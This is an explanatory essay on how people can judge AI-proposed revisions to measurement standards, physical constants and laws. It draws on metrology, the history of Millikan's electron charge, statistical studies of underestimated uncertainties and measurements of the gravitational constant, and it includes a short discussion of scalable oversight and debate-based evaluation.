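# Overseeing AI systems that propose revisions to measurement standards and scientific laws

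## What it means to revise a measurement or a law

Metrology, the science of measurement, covers units, the objects and instruments that make them usable, and the methods for stating how far a result may be from the truth. Metrologists sometimes revise their standards, and physicists revise measured constants and laws when the evidence goes against them. AI systems now do expert calculations in theoretical physics and find mistakes in published work, so they can also propose such revisions, possibly more than specialists can read. The problem is how to tell whether these proposals are right.

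### From a shop scale to the Planck constant

A measured value is a number multiplied by a unit, and the unit is a reference amount of the same quantity. For example, 25 metres per second and 90 kilometres per hour are the same speed, and the numbers differ only because the units do. This example comes from *SP 330*, the American edition of the official description of the International System of Units (SI), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US national measurement laboratory.

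A measurement standard, such as a metal weight of known mass or a clock of known frequency, makes a unit available for comparison. A measured constant is a quantity that is known only through experiment and, as far as anyone knows, has the same value everywhere. One example is the gravitational constant, which sets the strength of gravity. A task group of CODATA, an international committee on scientific data, combines the results of available experiments and publishes recommended values for many such constants. A scientific law relates quantities to one another over some range of conditions. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them.

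Even a grocery scale's reading depends on a chain of other measurements, which NIST's *How Do You Know If Grocery Store Scales Are Accurate?* describes for American stores. An inspector loads the scale with weights of one, two and five pounds up to its capacity, usually 30 pounds. Moisture and wear change those weights slightly, so a state or local laboratory periodically compares them with its working standards. The laboratory calibrates the working standards against reference weights from NIST, and the reference weights go back to NIST from time to time for comparison with the official kilogram. Metrologists call a measurement traceable when an unbroken chain of comparisons connects it to the definition of the unit. Each comparison adds some uncertainty. That hardly matters for bananas, but for truffles at $1,000 a pound, an error of a hundredth of a pound changes the price by $10.

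Until 2019 the chain ended at the international prototype, a platinum-iridium cylinder in France whose mass was one kilogram by definition. This was simple, but, as NIST points out, an object can get lost or damaged, or can change. If the prototype lost a little metal, the mass of every other object, expressed in kilograms, went up even though the object itself had not changed. The definition now rests on a fixed value of the Planck constant, which in quantum physics relates the energy of a photon to its frequency. Because the constant is not an object that other masses can be compared with, an experiment has to turn the definition into an actual mass. Such an experiment is called a realisation of the kilogram.

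The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), the intergovernmental organisation that looks after the SI, describes two ways to realise the kilogram from its definition in its *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025). A Kibble balance balances an object's weight against an electromagnetic force, and quantum electrical standards tie the size of that force to the Planck constant. The other method uses a nearly perfect sphere of crystalline silicon. Experimenters use the Planck constant to work out the mass of one silicon atom, then add up the masses of all the atoms in the sphere's volume. Both methods combine many high-accuracy measurements, and each has its own possible sources of error. Although the definition is exact, realisations have disagreed by more than their stated uncertainties, so laboratories currently share an averaged "consensus value" of the kilogram.

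### Random and systematic error

If a balance repeatedly weighs a weight of exactly 1,000 grams, its readings might scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 50 milligrams. This scatter is random error, caused by draughts and vibration that push some readings up and others down. Averaging many readings removes most of it. The standard uncertainty of the mean of n independent readings is the standard deviation divided by √n, so for 100 readings it is 50/10, or 5 milligrams.

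Now suppose a technician calibrated the balance with a worn weight, so that every reading is 20 milligrams too high. The average of 100 readings is then close to 1,000.020 grams. After 10,000 readings, the scatter contributes only half a milligram, and the average is still 1,000.020 grams. This is systematic error, which shifts all readings the same way and which repetition does not reveal.

In one respect the extra readings make matters worse, because they shrink the standard uncertainty but not the shift. A shift of 20 milligrams is small next to a scatter of 50. But after 100 readings the result lies four standard uncertainties from the true value, and after 10,000 it lies forty away. The experimenter cannot detect this from the data.

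According to the vocabulary of metrology published by the JCGM (2012), a joint committee of eight international organisations, metrologists used to treat random and systematic error separately and had no rule for combining them. Since a recommendation of 1980, they have preferred to estimate some components of uncertainty from statistics and the rest from other information, such as an instrument's history, and to combine them all as variances. A laboratory with a statistical uncertainty of 5 milligrams that allowed 20 milligrams for its calibration would report √(5² + 20²), or about 21 milligrams, and its result would be compatible with the truth. But a laboratory can allow only for the sources of error it has thought of, and the JCGM states that the method assumes nobody made a mistake in performing the measurement.

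If a laboratory calibrates with a worn weight, a second laboratory will expose the error only if it calibrates with a different weight. A second AI system that reanalyses the first laboratory's readings will not expose it, because those readings depend on the worn weight. A check is independent to the extent that it does not share instruments, data, assumptions or an AI model with the claim it tests. Most of the work in judging a proposed revision is finding out how independent the checks are.

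### Why nobody can find the speed of light "wrong"

Since 2019 the SI has been defined by seven constants with exact numerical values: a frequency of the caesium atom, the speed of light, the Planck constant, the elementary charge, the Boltzmann constant, the Avogadro constant and a conversion factor for visible light. The speed of light has had its fixed value since 1983. NIST explains that the number times the unit must equal the constant, and the constant does not change. Fixing the number therefore fixes the unit. For example, one metre is the distance that light travels in vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second.

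Suppose an AI system analyses a laboratory's timings of light pulses along an evacuated one-kilometre track and obtains 299,792,500 metres per second, 42 more than the official speed of light. This result cannot count against the official value, because the metre is defined as the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. The claim is now about the laboratory's realisation of the units, since the track may be about 0.14 millimetres short of a kilometre or the clock may run slow.

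The 2019 revision moved other uncertainties in the same way. It gave the Planck constant, which physicists used to measure, an exact value, so they now have to measure the mass of the prototype kilogram, which used to be exact. When the definition changed, the old and new versions agreed to within a standard uncertainty of one part in a hundred million, or 10 micrograms in a kilogram. The magnetic permeability of the vacuum also changed from an exact value to a measured one. An AI system trained largely on older textbooks could easily confuse which of these quantities are exact and which are measured.

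Whether the defining constants are in fact constant is still an open question. Some versions of it can be tested without a metre. For example, an experimenter who suspects that blue light travels faster than red light in vacuum can time them against each other over the same path. A slow change over time is harder to detect, because rulers and clocks could change along with the light. Physicists therefore look for drift in numbers that have no units, above all the fine-structure constant, α = e²/(2ε₀hc), which expresses the strength of the electromagnetic force. Here e is the elementary charge, h the Planck constant and c the speed of light. All three now have fixed values, so in SI units any drift in α would appear as a drift in ε₀, the electric constant. Some theories predict a drift, but according to NIST, experiments have limited it so tightly that it could not affect any foreseeable practical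 measurement.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

"The accepted value is wrong" can thus mean quite different things, and evidence that would settle one claim may be irrelevant to another.

The most ordinary claim is that a recommended value is wrong. Such values can change without wider disruption. For example, the version history of BIPM's *The International System of Units* (2019) lists a revised value for the dalton, the unit of atomic mass, in August 2025, while the seven defining constants stayed the same. The claim needs support from a measurement by a different method, precise enough to distinguish the old value from the new. Without one, a specific fault in an earlier experiment is enough if its calculated effect matches the discrepancy. Reanalyzing the old data can expose an arithmetic error but not a worn calibration weight that left no trace in the data.

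A revision can also claim that an assumption used in deriving values is false. Laboratories calculate most results from instrument readings, and those calculations rely on assumptions. For example, when a laboratory compares a steel kilogram with a platinum-iridium one in air, the steel displaces about 125 cubic centimetres of air and the alloy about 47. At an air density of 1.2 milligrams per cubic centimetre, buoyancy makes the steel seem about 94 milligrams lighter than the alloy, and the laboratory corrects for this with a formula for the density of air. If the formula were off by one per cent, every laboratory that used it would be wrong by nearly a milligram in the same direction, so their agreement would not show that their results were correct. The assumption has to be tested separately, by weighing in vacuum or by measuring the density of the air directly. If the assumption proves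 false, someone has to recalculate every value that depended on it.

An AI system might also claim that a law fails in some range of conditions. Two episodes from astronomy show how hard it is to tell a failed law from a false assumption. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's law of gravitation, because an unknown planet, Neptune, was pulling on it. Mercury strayed too, by about 43 arcseconds a century, and astronomers looked for another unknown planet, but there was none. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the discrepancy, and Newton's law turned out to be an approximation that is slightly off so close to the Sun. A claim that a law fails therefore needs a deviation well beyond the measurement uncertainty, in more than one kind of apparatus, after a serious search for ordinary causes.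 Any replacement must also reproduce the old law's results wherever people have tested it well. Revising a law can also affect measurement standards. Metrologists already use general relativity to correct the best clocks for a shift of about one part in 10¹⁶ for each metre of altitude, so an error in the theory would cause an error in timekeeping.

The final kind of claim is that a unit or standard should be defined differently. No measurement can prove such a claim, because it is a proposal about what would serve people better. On 15 October 2026 the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM), the assembly of states with authority over the SI, decided that Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil time in most countries, will run without leap seconds from 20 May 2027. Nobody had discovered an error in UTC. Leap seconds keep clocks in step with the Earth's rotation, but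 according to Xinhua's *La CGPM décide de mettre en œuvre un UTC continu* (2026) they can cause malfunctions in transport, energy and telecommunications systems that depend on continuous time.

The planned redefinition of the second is similar. Optical clocks are about 100 times more accurate than caesium clocks, but the change still depends on consensus about one option and on meeting every mandatory criterion, according to *Roadmap towards the redefinition of the SI second*, a conference talk by Dimarcq, the president of the committee in charge. The target date is 2030. An AI system could calculate which atom promises the smallest uncertainty, but that would settle only part of the question.

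### What AI systems do in physics, late in 2026

AI systems have become very good at well-defined calculations in physics. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of the 50 unpublished research problems in a test called TheoPhysEval, at an average cost of under $3 per correct answer. A physicist wrote that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 recreated the core of his doctoral thesis in ten hours, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation.

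A more relevant example for revisions is Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, who runs one of his old papers a day through Astra to look for missed errors. He told Kagan-Kans that it comments on nearly all of them. This is one person's impression, and a comment may not identify an error. Still, almost nobody used to have time to recheck the literature paper by paper, and now it takes little effort.

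AI programs also design experiments. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe arrangements for producing quantum entanglement, and designs for gravitational-wave detectors, that no human physicist had found. Laboratories have built many of the experiments that came out of this work. People usually need weeks to understand why such a design works.

It is unclear whether any official constant or standard has yet changed because an AI system proposed it. An AI system has no formal way to make such a proposal. Under the rules reproduced in BIPM's *28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026), each state has one vote at the General Conference, and drafts reach it through committees. The starting date for time without leap seconds came from the consultative committee on time, and the CIPM (2026), the international committee that supervises the BIPM, endorsed it before the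 conference met. The latest adjustment to the kilogram's consensus value, which BIPM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) puts at minus 12 micrograms, came from comparisons between laboratories. A metrologist who found an error with an AI system's help would presumably submit it to the same committees under their own name, so the official record might not show the AI system's role.

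### A hard case for scalable oversight

In AI safety research, scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two definitions from the literature. Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 to mean the effective use of limited human oversight in training AI models, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 to mean the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The term now also covers the methods for doing this. Bodkin and colleagues see progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production. They also expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers well before its difficulty does, which would probably also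 be true for anyone judging a daily list of comments on old physics papers.

Researchers usually test an oversight method on questions whose answers they already know. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge, and the researchers count how often the judge picks the answer they treat as correct. With a disputed constant, the obvious answer to grade by is the accepted value, which is what is in dispute. If the researchers grade by it, each correct revision counts as a mistake, and a judge who always sides with the textbook gets a perfect score. Grading by the AI system's value would assume what the system has yet to show. The researchers can leave disputed questions out, but then a good score is little evidence of how the method would do on them.

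Mathematics mostly avoids this, because a computer program can check a formal proof line by line, but no program can tell from a published paper that a calibration weight had worn. *AI for Science*, by the organisers of a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, describes the general problem as how to judge AI-generated claims when the truth is "expensive, delayed, incomplete, or unavailable". For a claim about a constant or a law, the truth is usually "expensive" and "delayed", since a good enough experiment will find it.

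Checking a result can be easier than finding it. Once an AI system has pointed to the faulty line in a derivation, a competent physicist can often rework that line in an afternoon. The designs that Krenn and Champion describe can be shown to work in the laboratory before anyone understands them. But checking a claim that some constant is off by a few parts in a million takes another long measurement, with systematic errors of its own, and people have to decide whether the claim deserves one before they know if it is true. Old disputes that later experiments settled are the closest available check on how well people make that decision.

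## The charge of the electron: an error that lasted two decades

In 1913 Robert Millikan, a physicist at the University of Chicago, published a value for the charge of the electron that was about 0.6% too low. Physicists used it, or values close to it, until the 1930s. Millikan had worked carefully, and had himself pointed to the viscosity of air, which turned out to be the main source of the error.

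### How the oil-drop experiment worked

Earlier physicists had looked for a smallest electric charge by watching clouds of charged water droplets. According to APS Physics, their results were not entirely convincing because they averaged over many droplets of various sizes. Millikan and his students noticed that a strong electric field dispersed the cloud and left a few droplets, which they could watch one at a time. But the water evaporated too quickly, so Millikan and his student Harvey Fletcher switched to oil.

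The experimenter sprays fine oil drops between two horizontal metal plates and follows one through a microscope. With the electric field off, the drop falls and soon reaches a constant speed v₁, at which air drag balances its weight. A drop with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre falls about a tenth of a millimetre per second. The experimenter then switches on a field E that pulls the charged drop upwards, and times it again as it climbs at a constant speed v₂.

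Such a drop is too small to measure accurately by eye, so Millikan calculated its radius a from the speed of its fall. Stokes's law gives the drag on a small sphere as 6πηav, where v is its speed and η is the viscosity of the air, a measure of how strongly the air resists flow. Drag equals weight when

(4/3)πa³ρg = 6πηav₁, which gives a = √(9ηv₁/2ρg).

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and ρ is the density of the oil minus that of the air. When the drop climbs, the electric force qE has to overcome both its weight and the drag, so its charge is

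q = 6πηa(v₁ + v₂)/E.

The viscosity η appears in this formula twice, once directly and once inside the square root for a, so the calculated charge is proportional to η × √η, or η to the power 3/2. Millikan also corrected Stokes's law slightly, because drops this small partly slip between the air molecules. He found that the charges on his drops were whole multiples of one amount, which he took to be the charge of the electron, e.

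### Why the usual explanation does not add up

Millikan's result was 4.774 ± 0.009 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units (esu), an older unit of charge. The modern value is 4.8032 × 10⁻¹⁰ esu. His result was too low by 0.0292 × 10⁻¹⁰ esu, which is 0.61% of the modern value and 3.2 times his stated error. *The Charge That Crept*, in which the anonymous website Artificial Wasteland checks the story against the original papers, notes that Millikan meant ±0.009 as the limits of his uncertainty, not as a narrower error bar.

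Millikan used 1.8240 × 10⁻⁴ poise for the viscosity of air, 0.60% below the modern figure of about 1.835 × 10⁻⁴ for dry air at the same temperature. Because the calculated charge varies as the 3/2 power of the viscosity, this error should have made his charge 0.9% too low. His charge was only about 0.6% too low, which would take a viscosity error of about 0.41%, since (4.8032/4.774)^(2/3) ≈ 1.0041. This rules out the popular explanation that a viscosity about 0.6% too low made the charge about 0.6% too low.

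Putting the modern viscosity into his result gives 4.817, which is about 0.3% too high. Another error in the experiment must have cancelled about a third of the viscosity error. Artificial Wasteland also notes the overshoot, and concludes that viscosity was the main error but not the only one. A person or an AI system that had found the viscosity error in 1914 would have been right about the viscosity of air but would still have proposed a wrong charge, though with only half the error.

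Millikan had also been careful about the viscosity of air. He took the mean of five determinations, two of them from his own laboratory, which agreed to within one part in two thousand. The mean was wrong by about twelve times that much, presumably because the five experiments shared some systematic error. Anyone who recalculated the charge from his drop measurements using the same mean would have confirmed his answer.

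### A second route, through crystals

The challenge came from X-rays. A crystal reflects X-rays at angles that depend on the ratio of their wavelength to the distance between the crystal's layers of atoms, so physicists needed that distance to find the wavelength. In the 1920s they usually calculated it from the crystal's density and the mass of its atoms, which together gave the number of atoms in a cubic centimetre. To find the mass of an atom, they used the Avogadro constant, the number of atoms in a mole. They calculated that constant by dividing the charge of a mole of electrons, known from electrolysis, by Millikan's e. His error about the air therefore carried over into their values for X-ray wavelengths.

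Experimenters could also do the calculation in reverse. They reflected X-rays at a very shallow angle from a ruled grating, a polished plate with fine lines cut at a known spacing, and obtained the wavelength without using e. They used the wavelength to calculate the distance between the crystal's layers, then the Avogadro constant, and then e. Since the number of atoms in a given volume depends on the cube of the distance between them, an error of 0.6% in e corresponds to only 0.2% in the wavelength. The method had weak points, such as flaws in the crystal or the grating, but it didn't rely on oil drops or the viscosity of air, so it was an independent check on the part of Millikan's work that was wrong.

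The first results were largely inconclusive. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time*, a list compiled from the original papers, includes a 1928 X-ray value by Wadlund that matches Millikan's to all four digits. In 1929 Erik Bäcklin obtained 4.793 with an uncertainty of about 0.014, so his result was compatible with both Millikan's value and the modern one. In 1931 J. A. Bearden reported 4.806 with an uncertainty of about 0.003, which put his value above Millikan's by more than ten times that uncertainty.

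It is easier to show that the correction was delayed than that physicists resisted it. In 1929 Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley, published the first broad review of the fundamental constants and recommended 4.770 for the charge, slightly below even Millikan's value. This was a reasonable choice at the time, because one X-ray result agreed with Millikan's and another was too imprecise to contradict it. A sceptic could still doubt Bearden's result in 1931, since a real crystal might be less regular than the calculation assumed, and the disagreement between the two methods did not by itself show which was wrong.

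New X-ray values for the charge and new measurements of the viscosity of air settled the matter. By 1935 Bäcklin, Bearden and Söderman had all obtained X-ray values between 4.803 and 4.807, Bearden's with an uncertainty of 0.0005. Between 1935 and 1937 Gösta Kellström in Uppsala measured the viscosity of air with a rotating cylinder and found it about 0.6% higher than Millikan's figure. W. N. Bond's measurements with fine tubes supported this result. With Kellström's viscosity, the oil-drop charge became 4.818 ± 0.011, within about 1.3 error bars of the X-ray values. Physicists now had a specific fault in the old experiment that explained the direction and roughly the size of the discrepancy. In 1937 Birge recommended a value of 4.8029.

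Jesse DuMond of the California Institute of Technology also worked on the conflict, and from it he developed a general method for finding others like it. DuMond (1965) explains in *Pilgrims’ progress in search of the fundamental constants* that many experiments measure a combination of several constants rather than a single one. Each result then defines a surface in a space with one axis per constant, and its uncertainty gives the surface a thickness. If all the results are consistent, the surfaces meet at a point. If they do not meet, somebody has to find out which one is misplaced. The method works only when there are more experiments than constants, and before the X-ray work there was little for Millikan's value to conflict with.

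### Did later values creep upwards?

The case is famous largely because the physicist Richard Feynman described it to the graduating class at Caltech in 1974. In his account, each new value after Millikan's was a little higher than the last, until the values settled at the right number. He attributed this to physicists searching harder for errors in results far above Millikan's than in results close to his.

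The published values, mostly from SciPython, look different. The last column of the table gives each result's distance from the modern value in units of its own quoted error. This is only a rough guide because conventions for quoting errors varied. Birge's reviews, for example, quoted "probable errors", which are about two-thirds of a standard uncertainty.

| Year | Source of the value | Method | e (10⁻¹⁰ esu) | Distance in quoted errors |
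|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | oil drops | 4.774 | −3.2 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 4.774 | −4.2 |
| 1929 | Birge | review | 4.770 | −6.9 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 4.793 | −0.7 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 4.806 | +0.9 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 4.8036 | +0.8 |
| 1936 | Kellström | oil drops, new viscosity | 4.818 | +1.3 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | oil drops | 4.752 | −6.3 |
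| 1937 | Birge | review | 4.8029 | −0.6 |
| 1951 | DuMond and Cohen | review | 4.8022 | −14 |
| 1965 | Cohen and DuMond | review | 4.8030 | −1.1 |

The measured values did not climb steadily. X-ray values went from Millikan's number to slightly above the modern value within three years, and the two oil-drop values of 1936 fell on opposite sides of the modern value. Artificial Wasteland largely agrees about the measurements but says that the recommended values did rise gradually. Even that is doubtful, because Birge's two values in the table differ by 0.033, which is more than Millikan's entire error.

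Feynman may still have been right about how physicists behaved. Wadlund's result is the suspicious one, because it matches the expected number exactly and is too low by more than four times its own error bar. A table cannot show whether he stopped looking for mistakes once he got the expected answer or was just unlucky, and it leaves out the results that people threw away. The pattern is clearer in measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941, which agreed with one another on a value about 17 kilometres per second below today's.

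The 1951 review's value was thirty times closer to the truth than Millikan's, but its stated error was smaller by an even larger factor, so relative to that stated error it was much further off.

### How often stated uncertainties are too small

W. J. Youden, a statistical consultant at the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), thought that errors like the one in the electron's charge were closer to the rule than the exception. In *Systematic errors in physical constants* (1961), he wrote that when two laboratories determined the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the error that either had estimated. He later collected examples, which Cherry summarises in *Measurement Error*. Among 15 determinations of the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, published between 1895 and 1961, each new value lay outside the limits stated for the one before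 it. The results of 24 measurements of the speed of light spanned 3.5 kilometres per second, although half of the claimed errors were well under 0.5 kilometres per second.

In the most instructive example, a Canadian laboratory measured the acceleration due to gravity in Ottawa by timing the fall of a ruler in an evacuated tube. Dropping one ruler 32 times gave an average of 980.6139 centimetres per second squared. Another 32 drops with a second ruler, calibrated just as carefully, gave 980.6124. The scatter of the drops implies a standard uncertainty of only about 0.0002 for the difference, so the two averages lay nearly eight standard uncertainties apart. The laboratory could not have detected this disagreement by dropping only one of the rulers.

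Youden complained that because experimenters change almost nothing within a laboratory, while everything changes between laboratories, no one can trace a disagreement to its cause. He wanted experimenters to deliberately vary several parts of an experiment at once. For instance, a laboratory with two rulers, two clocks and two air pressures can divide 64 drops equally among four combinations, chosen so that each ruler, clock and pressure appears in two of them. It can then compare the rulers, the clocks and the pressures, using all 64 drops for each comparison.

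Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff measured the problem for official values in 1986. They took the recommended values of five constants from eight reviews published between 1929 and 1969 and counted how often a later, better value lay more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations away. If errors follow a normal distribution and the stated uncertainties are right, this should happen about 2% of the time. Artificial Wasteland reports that it happened 57% of the time.

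This figure rests on at most forty comparisons, and they were not independent. Successive reviews reused many of the same experiments, and an error in one constant spread to others. For instance, physicists derived the Planck constant h partly from measurements of h/e, so a charge that was too low made h too low as well. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, found that Birge's 1929 and 1932 values of h both differ significantly from the value recommended in 1941. The recommended values have converged since then, but several times they jumped by more than the error bars allow, and this pattern continues in the CODATA values published since 1973.

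Physicists were also overconfident about newer quantities. In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, Shlyakhter (1994) compared old and new values for the properties of particles and nuclei, keeping only cases where the new value was much more precise. He left out deviations above ten standard deviations to exclude most blunders. Large errors were still far more common than they would be under a normal distribution. Successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime got closer to the eventual value, but the gap did not shrink relative to each measurement's own error bars.

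### Bailey's 41,000 measurements

The largest study of this kind is by David Bailey, a physicist at the University of Toronto. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories. He included a quantity only if it had at least five independent measurements with clearly stated uncertainties. As the true values are mostly unknown, he compared the measurements with each other. For every pair he calculated

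z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²),

which is the difference between two results divided by their combined standard uncertainty. If a laboratory reports 100 ± 3 and another 120 ± 4, the difference is 20, the combined uncertainty is 5, and z is 4. He weighted the pairs so that a quantity counted in proportion to the number of its measurements.

A smaller set covered seven physical constants, including the Avogadro constant, the Planck constant, the gravitational constant and, for measurements before 1983, the speed of light. It had 320 measurements, which form 9,098 pairs. Another set came from "key comparisons", in which national laboratories measure the same standard or sample to see how well their results agree.

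| Chance that two results differ by more than | 2 uncertainties | 3 uncertainties | 5 uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Key comparisons | 23% | 13% | 6.2% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |

For the constants, five-sigma disagreements are more than 100,000 times as common as the normal distribution predicts. Widening all the error bars somewhat would not fix this, because the distribution has a different shape. The best fit was a Student t-distribution, which resembles the normal distribution in the middle but has much heavier tails. Far from the centre, the chance of a disagreement larger than z sigma falls roughly as 1/z^ν, where the parameter ν sets how heavy the tails are. For the constants, ν was about 1.8, so when z is large, doubling it makes a disagreement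 of that size only three or four times rarer.

Measurements of the gravitational constant, which notoriously disagree, account for a good part of this. Without them, ν rises to 3.2, but the distribution still puts a little over 1% of pairs beyond five sigma, about 20,000 times the rate under a normal distribution.

Some of the outliers were plain mistakes. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram when the true value was about 31. Others took years to explain. NIST's half-lives for several radioactive nuclei disagreed with other laboratories' values until somebody discovered that a ring for positioning the samples had slowly slipped over 35 years of use.

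Bailey also found some support for Feynman's suspicion. In physics, two measurements of the same quantity agree better when they were published close together, which suggests that expectations or shared methods made the results more similar. Truly independent measurements would probably disagree even more often.

### What a five-sigma discrepancy is worth

Suppose an AI system reports that a new measurement of some constant differs from an older one by five standard uncertainties (five sigma). In Bailey's data for the constants, gaps that large occur about once in 13 cases, whereas a normal distribution would produce them about once in 1.7 million. The gap is therefore much weaker evidence that the old value, or the physics behind it, is wrong than the normal distribution would suggest. Five-sigma disagreements in these data are more common than two-sigma disagreements would be under a normal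 distribution, and 5% of pairs differ by more than 7.2 sigma.

The discrepancy shows that at least one of the two results probably has a larger error than its uncertainty suggests, but not which one. An AI system that searched a thousand such pairs would find about 78 five-sigma conflicts, and probably nearly all would come from faulty measurements, old or new, rather than from a failure of a law.

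The same history counts against trusting the accepted value by default. If more than half of the mid-century recommended values missed by more than their stated 98% range, an overseer who rejects every proposed revision as absurd will often reject a correct one. The 57% figure is probably too high as a base rate for today's constants, because it comes from a small and dated sample. Bailey's percentages are not a direct substitute, because they count disagreements between individual measurements, and a recommended value normally combines several. A sensible starting assumption might be that between one percent and a few tens of percent of recommended values miss by several of their error bars, depending on the constant and on how many different methods support it. These errors are usually in a late digit. Millikan's value, one of the most famous errors in physics, was still right to within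 1%.

The number of methods matters in Bailey's explanation of the heavy tails. Researchers compare results obtained under different conditions, and they are likely to notice and correct a large systematic error unless all the conditions share it. More independent checks therefore make the tails lighter. Fitting this model to the data suggests that the effective number of independent checks is usually small, even where researchers made many. The model is plausible but not proved. It fits the case of Millikan's viscosity value, where five determinations apparently amounted to little more than one independent check.

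One remedy would be to multiply all stated uncertainties by a default safety factor taken from the historical record, as Shlyakhter proposed. CODATA, by contrast, applies its expansion factors only when experiments already disagree. Before the X-ray results there was no such disagreement, so only the default factor would have widened Millikan's uncertainty. But a default factor can also hide a real conflict. If Bearden had multiplied his uncertainty by ten in 1931, his conflict with Millikan would have shrunk to about one combined error bar, and nobody would have had much reason to remeasure the viscosity of air. Grégis calls this a dilemma of safety versus precision, and describes how physicists working on the constants defended precise claims by arguing that later work would find and correct the errors.

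### Is modern practice better?

One could object that much of this evidence is old. Henrion and Fischhoff's reviews end in 1969, before metrologists agreed on a common way to combine uncertainties. Since then, particle physicists have also adopted blind analysis, which makes it harder to steer a result towards the expected value.

Some of Bailey's results support the objection. For physical standards such as mass, length and voltage, measurements by the six most active national laboratories had a ν of about 10. At that level he expects about 0.1% of results to be five-sigma outliers, which is far lower than 7.8% but still about a thousand times the rate for a normal distribution. Data on stable particles also improved, with a ν of 7.6 for measurements since 2000, compared with 3.5 for the whole set. Part of that improvement may only reflect the fact that two very similar experiments supplied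 more than a third of the newer measurements.

Elsewhere he found little improvement. Excluding data from before 2000 did not make the tails lighter for most kinds of data, and for the physical constants ν fell to 1.3, though this was based on few measurements. The comparisons between laboratories had the heaviest tails of all, even though 93% of those data were less than 16 years old. The six leading laboratories did no better than others when they measured quantities such as mercury in salmon or chromium in steel.

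Modern values of physical constants have also changed by more than their error bars. The CODATA values of the fine-structure constant for 2006 and 2010 differ by 6.5 standard uncertainties because of a mistake in a long theoretical calculation. In 1999 a Japanese laboratory's value for the Avogadro constant was off by about nine standard uncertainties because of subtle irregularities in its silicon. Redoing the calculation could have exposed the first error but not the second.

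The best-performing laboratories in Bailey's study share methods and compare their results regularly. This removes many mistakes, but a bias in the shared method can survive until somebody introduces a different method. For example, counting atoms in silicon revealed inconsistencies with earlier Kibble balance measurements, and both methods improved as a result.

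## The gravitational constant and the kilogram: changing an official value

The gravitational constant is the G in Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r². CODATA's recommended value is 6.67430 ± 0.00015, in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², an uncertainty of 22 parts per million (ppm). The fine-structure constant, which expresses the strength of the electromagnetic force, has about 100,000 times less uncertainty, according to Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down*. The motion of a satellite gives only the product of G and the Earth's mass. Jentschura (2026) notes in *Space-Based Lock-In Determination of Newton's Gravitational Constant* that two recent values of that product differ by less than 0.02 ppm. But to get G by itself, physicists have to measure the pull between objects small enough to weigh.

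That pull is extremely weak, and the experiments give different results. Rothleitner and Schlamminger (2025), in *Activities of Working Group 13 “Newtonian Constant of Gravitation, G”*, put the spread of results from the past forty years at about 100 ppm, although the stated uncertainty of the best experiments is 12 ppm. No type of experiment gives consistently high or low values, so physicists cannot attribute the spread to one method.

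### Repeating an old measurement

Two of the highest results came from the BIPM. According to the review *Precision measurement of the Newtonian gravitational constant*, BIPM physicists obtained 6.67559 in 2001, then rebuilt most of the apparatus and measured again. The second result, after a correction in 2014, was 6.67554. The two results agree closely, but they are 193 and 186 ppm above CODATA's value.

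Physicists who doubt a value of G usually build a new experiment, which adds another result to an already scattered set. Stephan Schlamminger of NIST decided instead to repeat the BIPM measurement with the same equipment. The BIPM shipped its balance to Maryland in 2016, according to Scientific American's *One scientist’s 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity*. Schlamminger told The Debrief, in *Sealed in an Envelope for a Decade*, that nobody had repeated a measurement of G before.

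The instrument is a torsion balance, which measures a small force by how far it twists a thin strip. As NIST describes it, four cylinders stand on a disk that hangs from a copper-beryllium ribbon about as thick as a human hair. Four larger cylinders stand around them on a carousel. When the carousel turns, the outer cylinders pull the inner ones sideways, and the ribbon twists. All of this happens in a vacuum chamber.

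The team measured the twisting force, or torque, in two ways. In the first, they let the disk turn freely and measured the angle θ it turned through. The torque is κθ, where κ is the stiffness of the suspension, which experimenters can work out from how quickly the disk swings. In the second, they put a voltage V on electrodes beside the inner cylinders and adjusted it until the electric force held the disk still. The torque is then ½V² × dC/dθ, where dC/dθ is the rate at which the capacitance of the electrodes changes with the angle. In both cases the torque is proportional to G, so the team could calculate G from the torque, the masses and the distances between them.

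An error in the stiffness would affect only the first method and an error in the voltage only the second, but both use the same cylinders, ribbon and vacuum chamber. According to Starts With Bang's *A new experiment deepens the physics mystery over “big G”* (2026), a mistake of a thousandth of a millimetre in one distance could change G by more than 12 ppm, and comparing the two methods would not expose it. The team ran the experiment with both copper and sapphire cylinders in case the material mattered.

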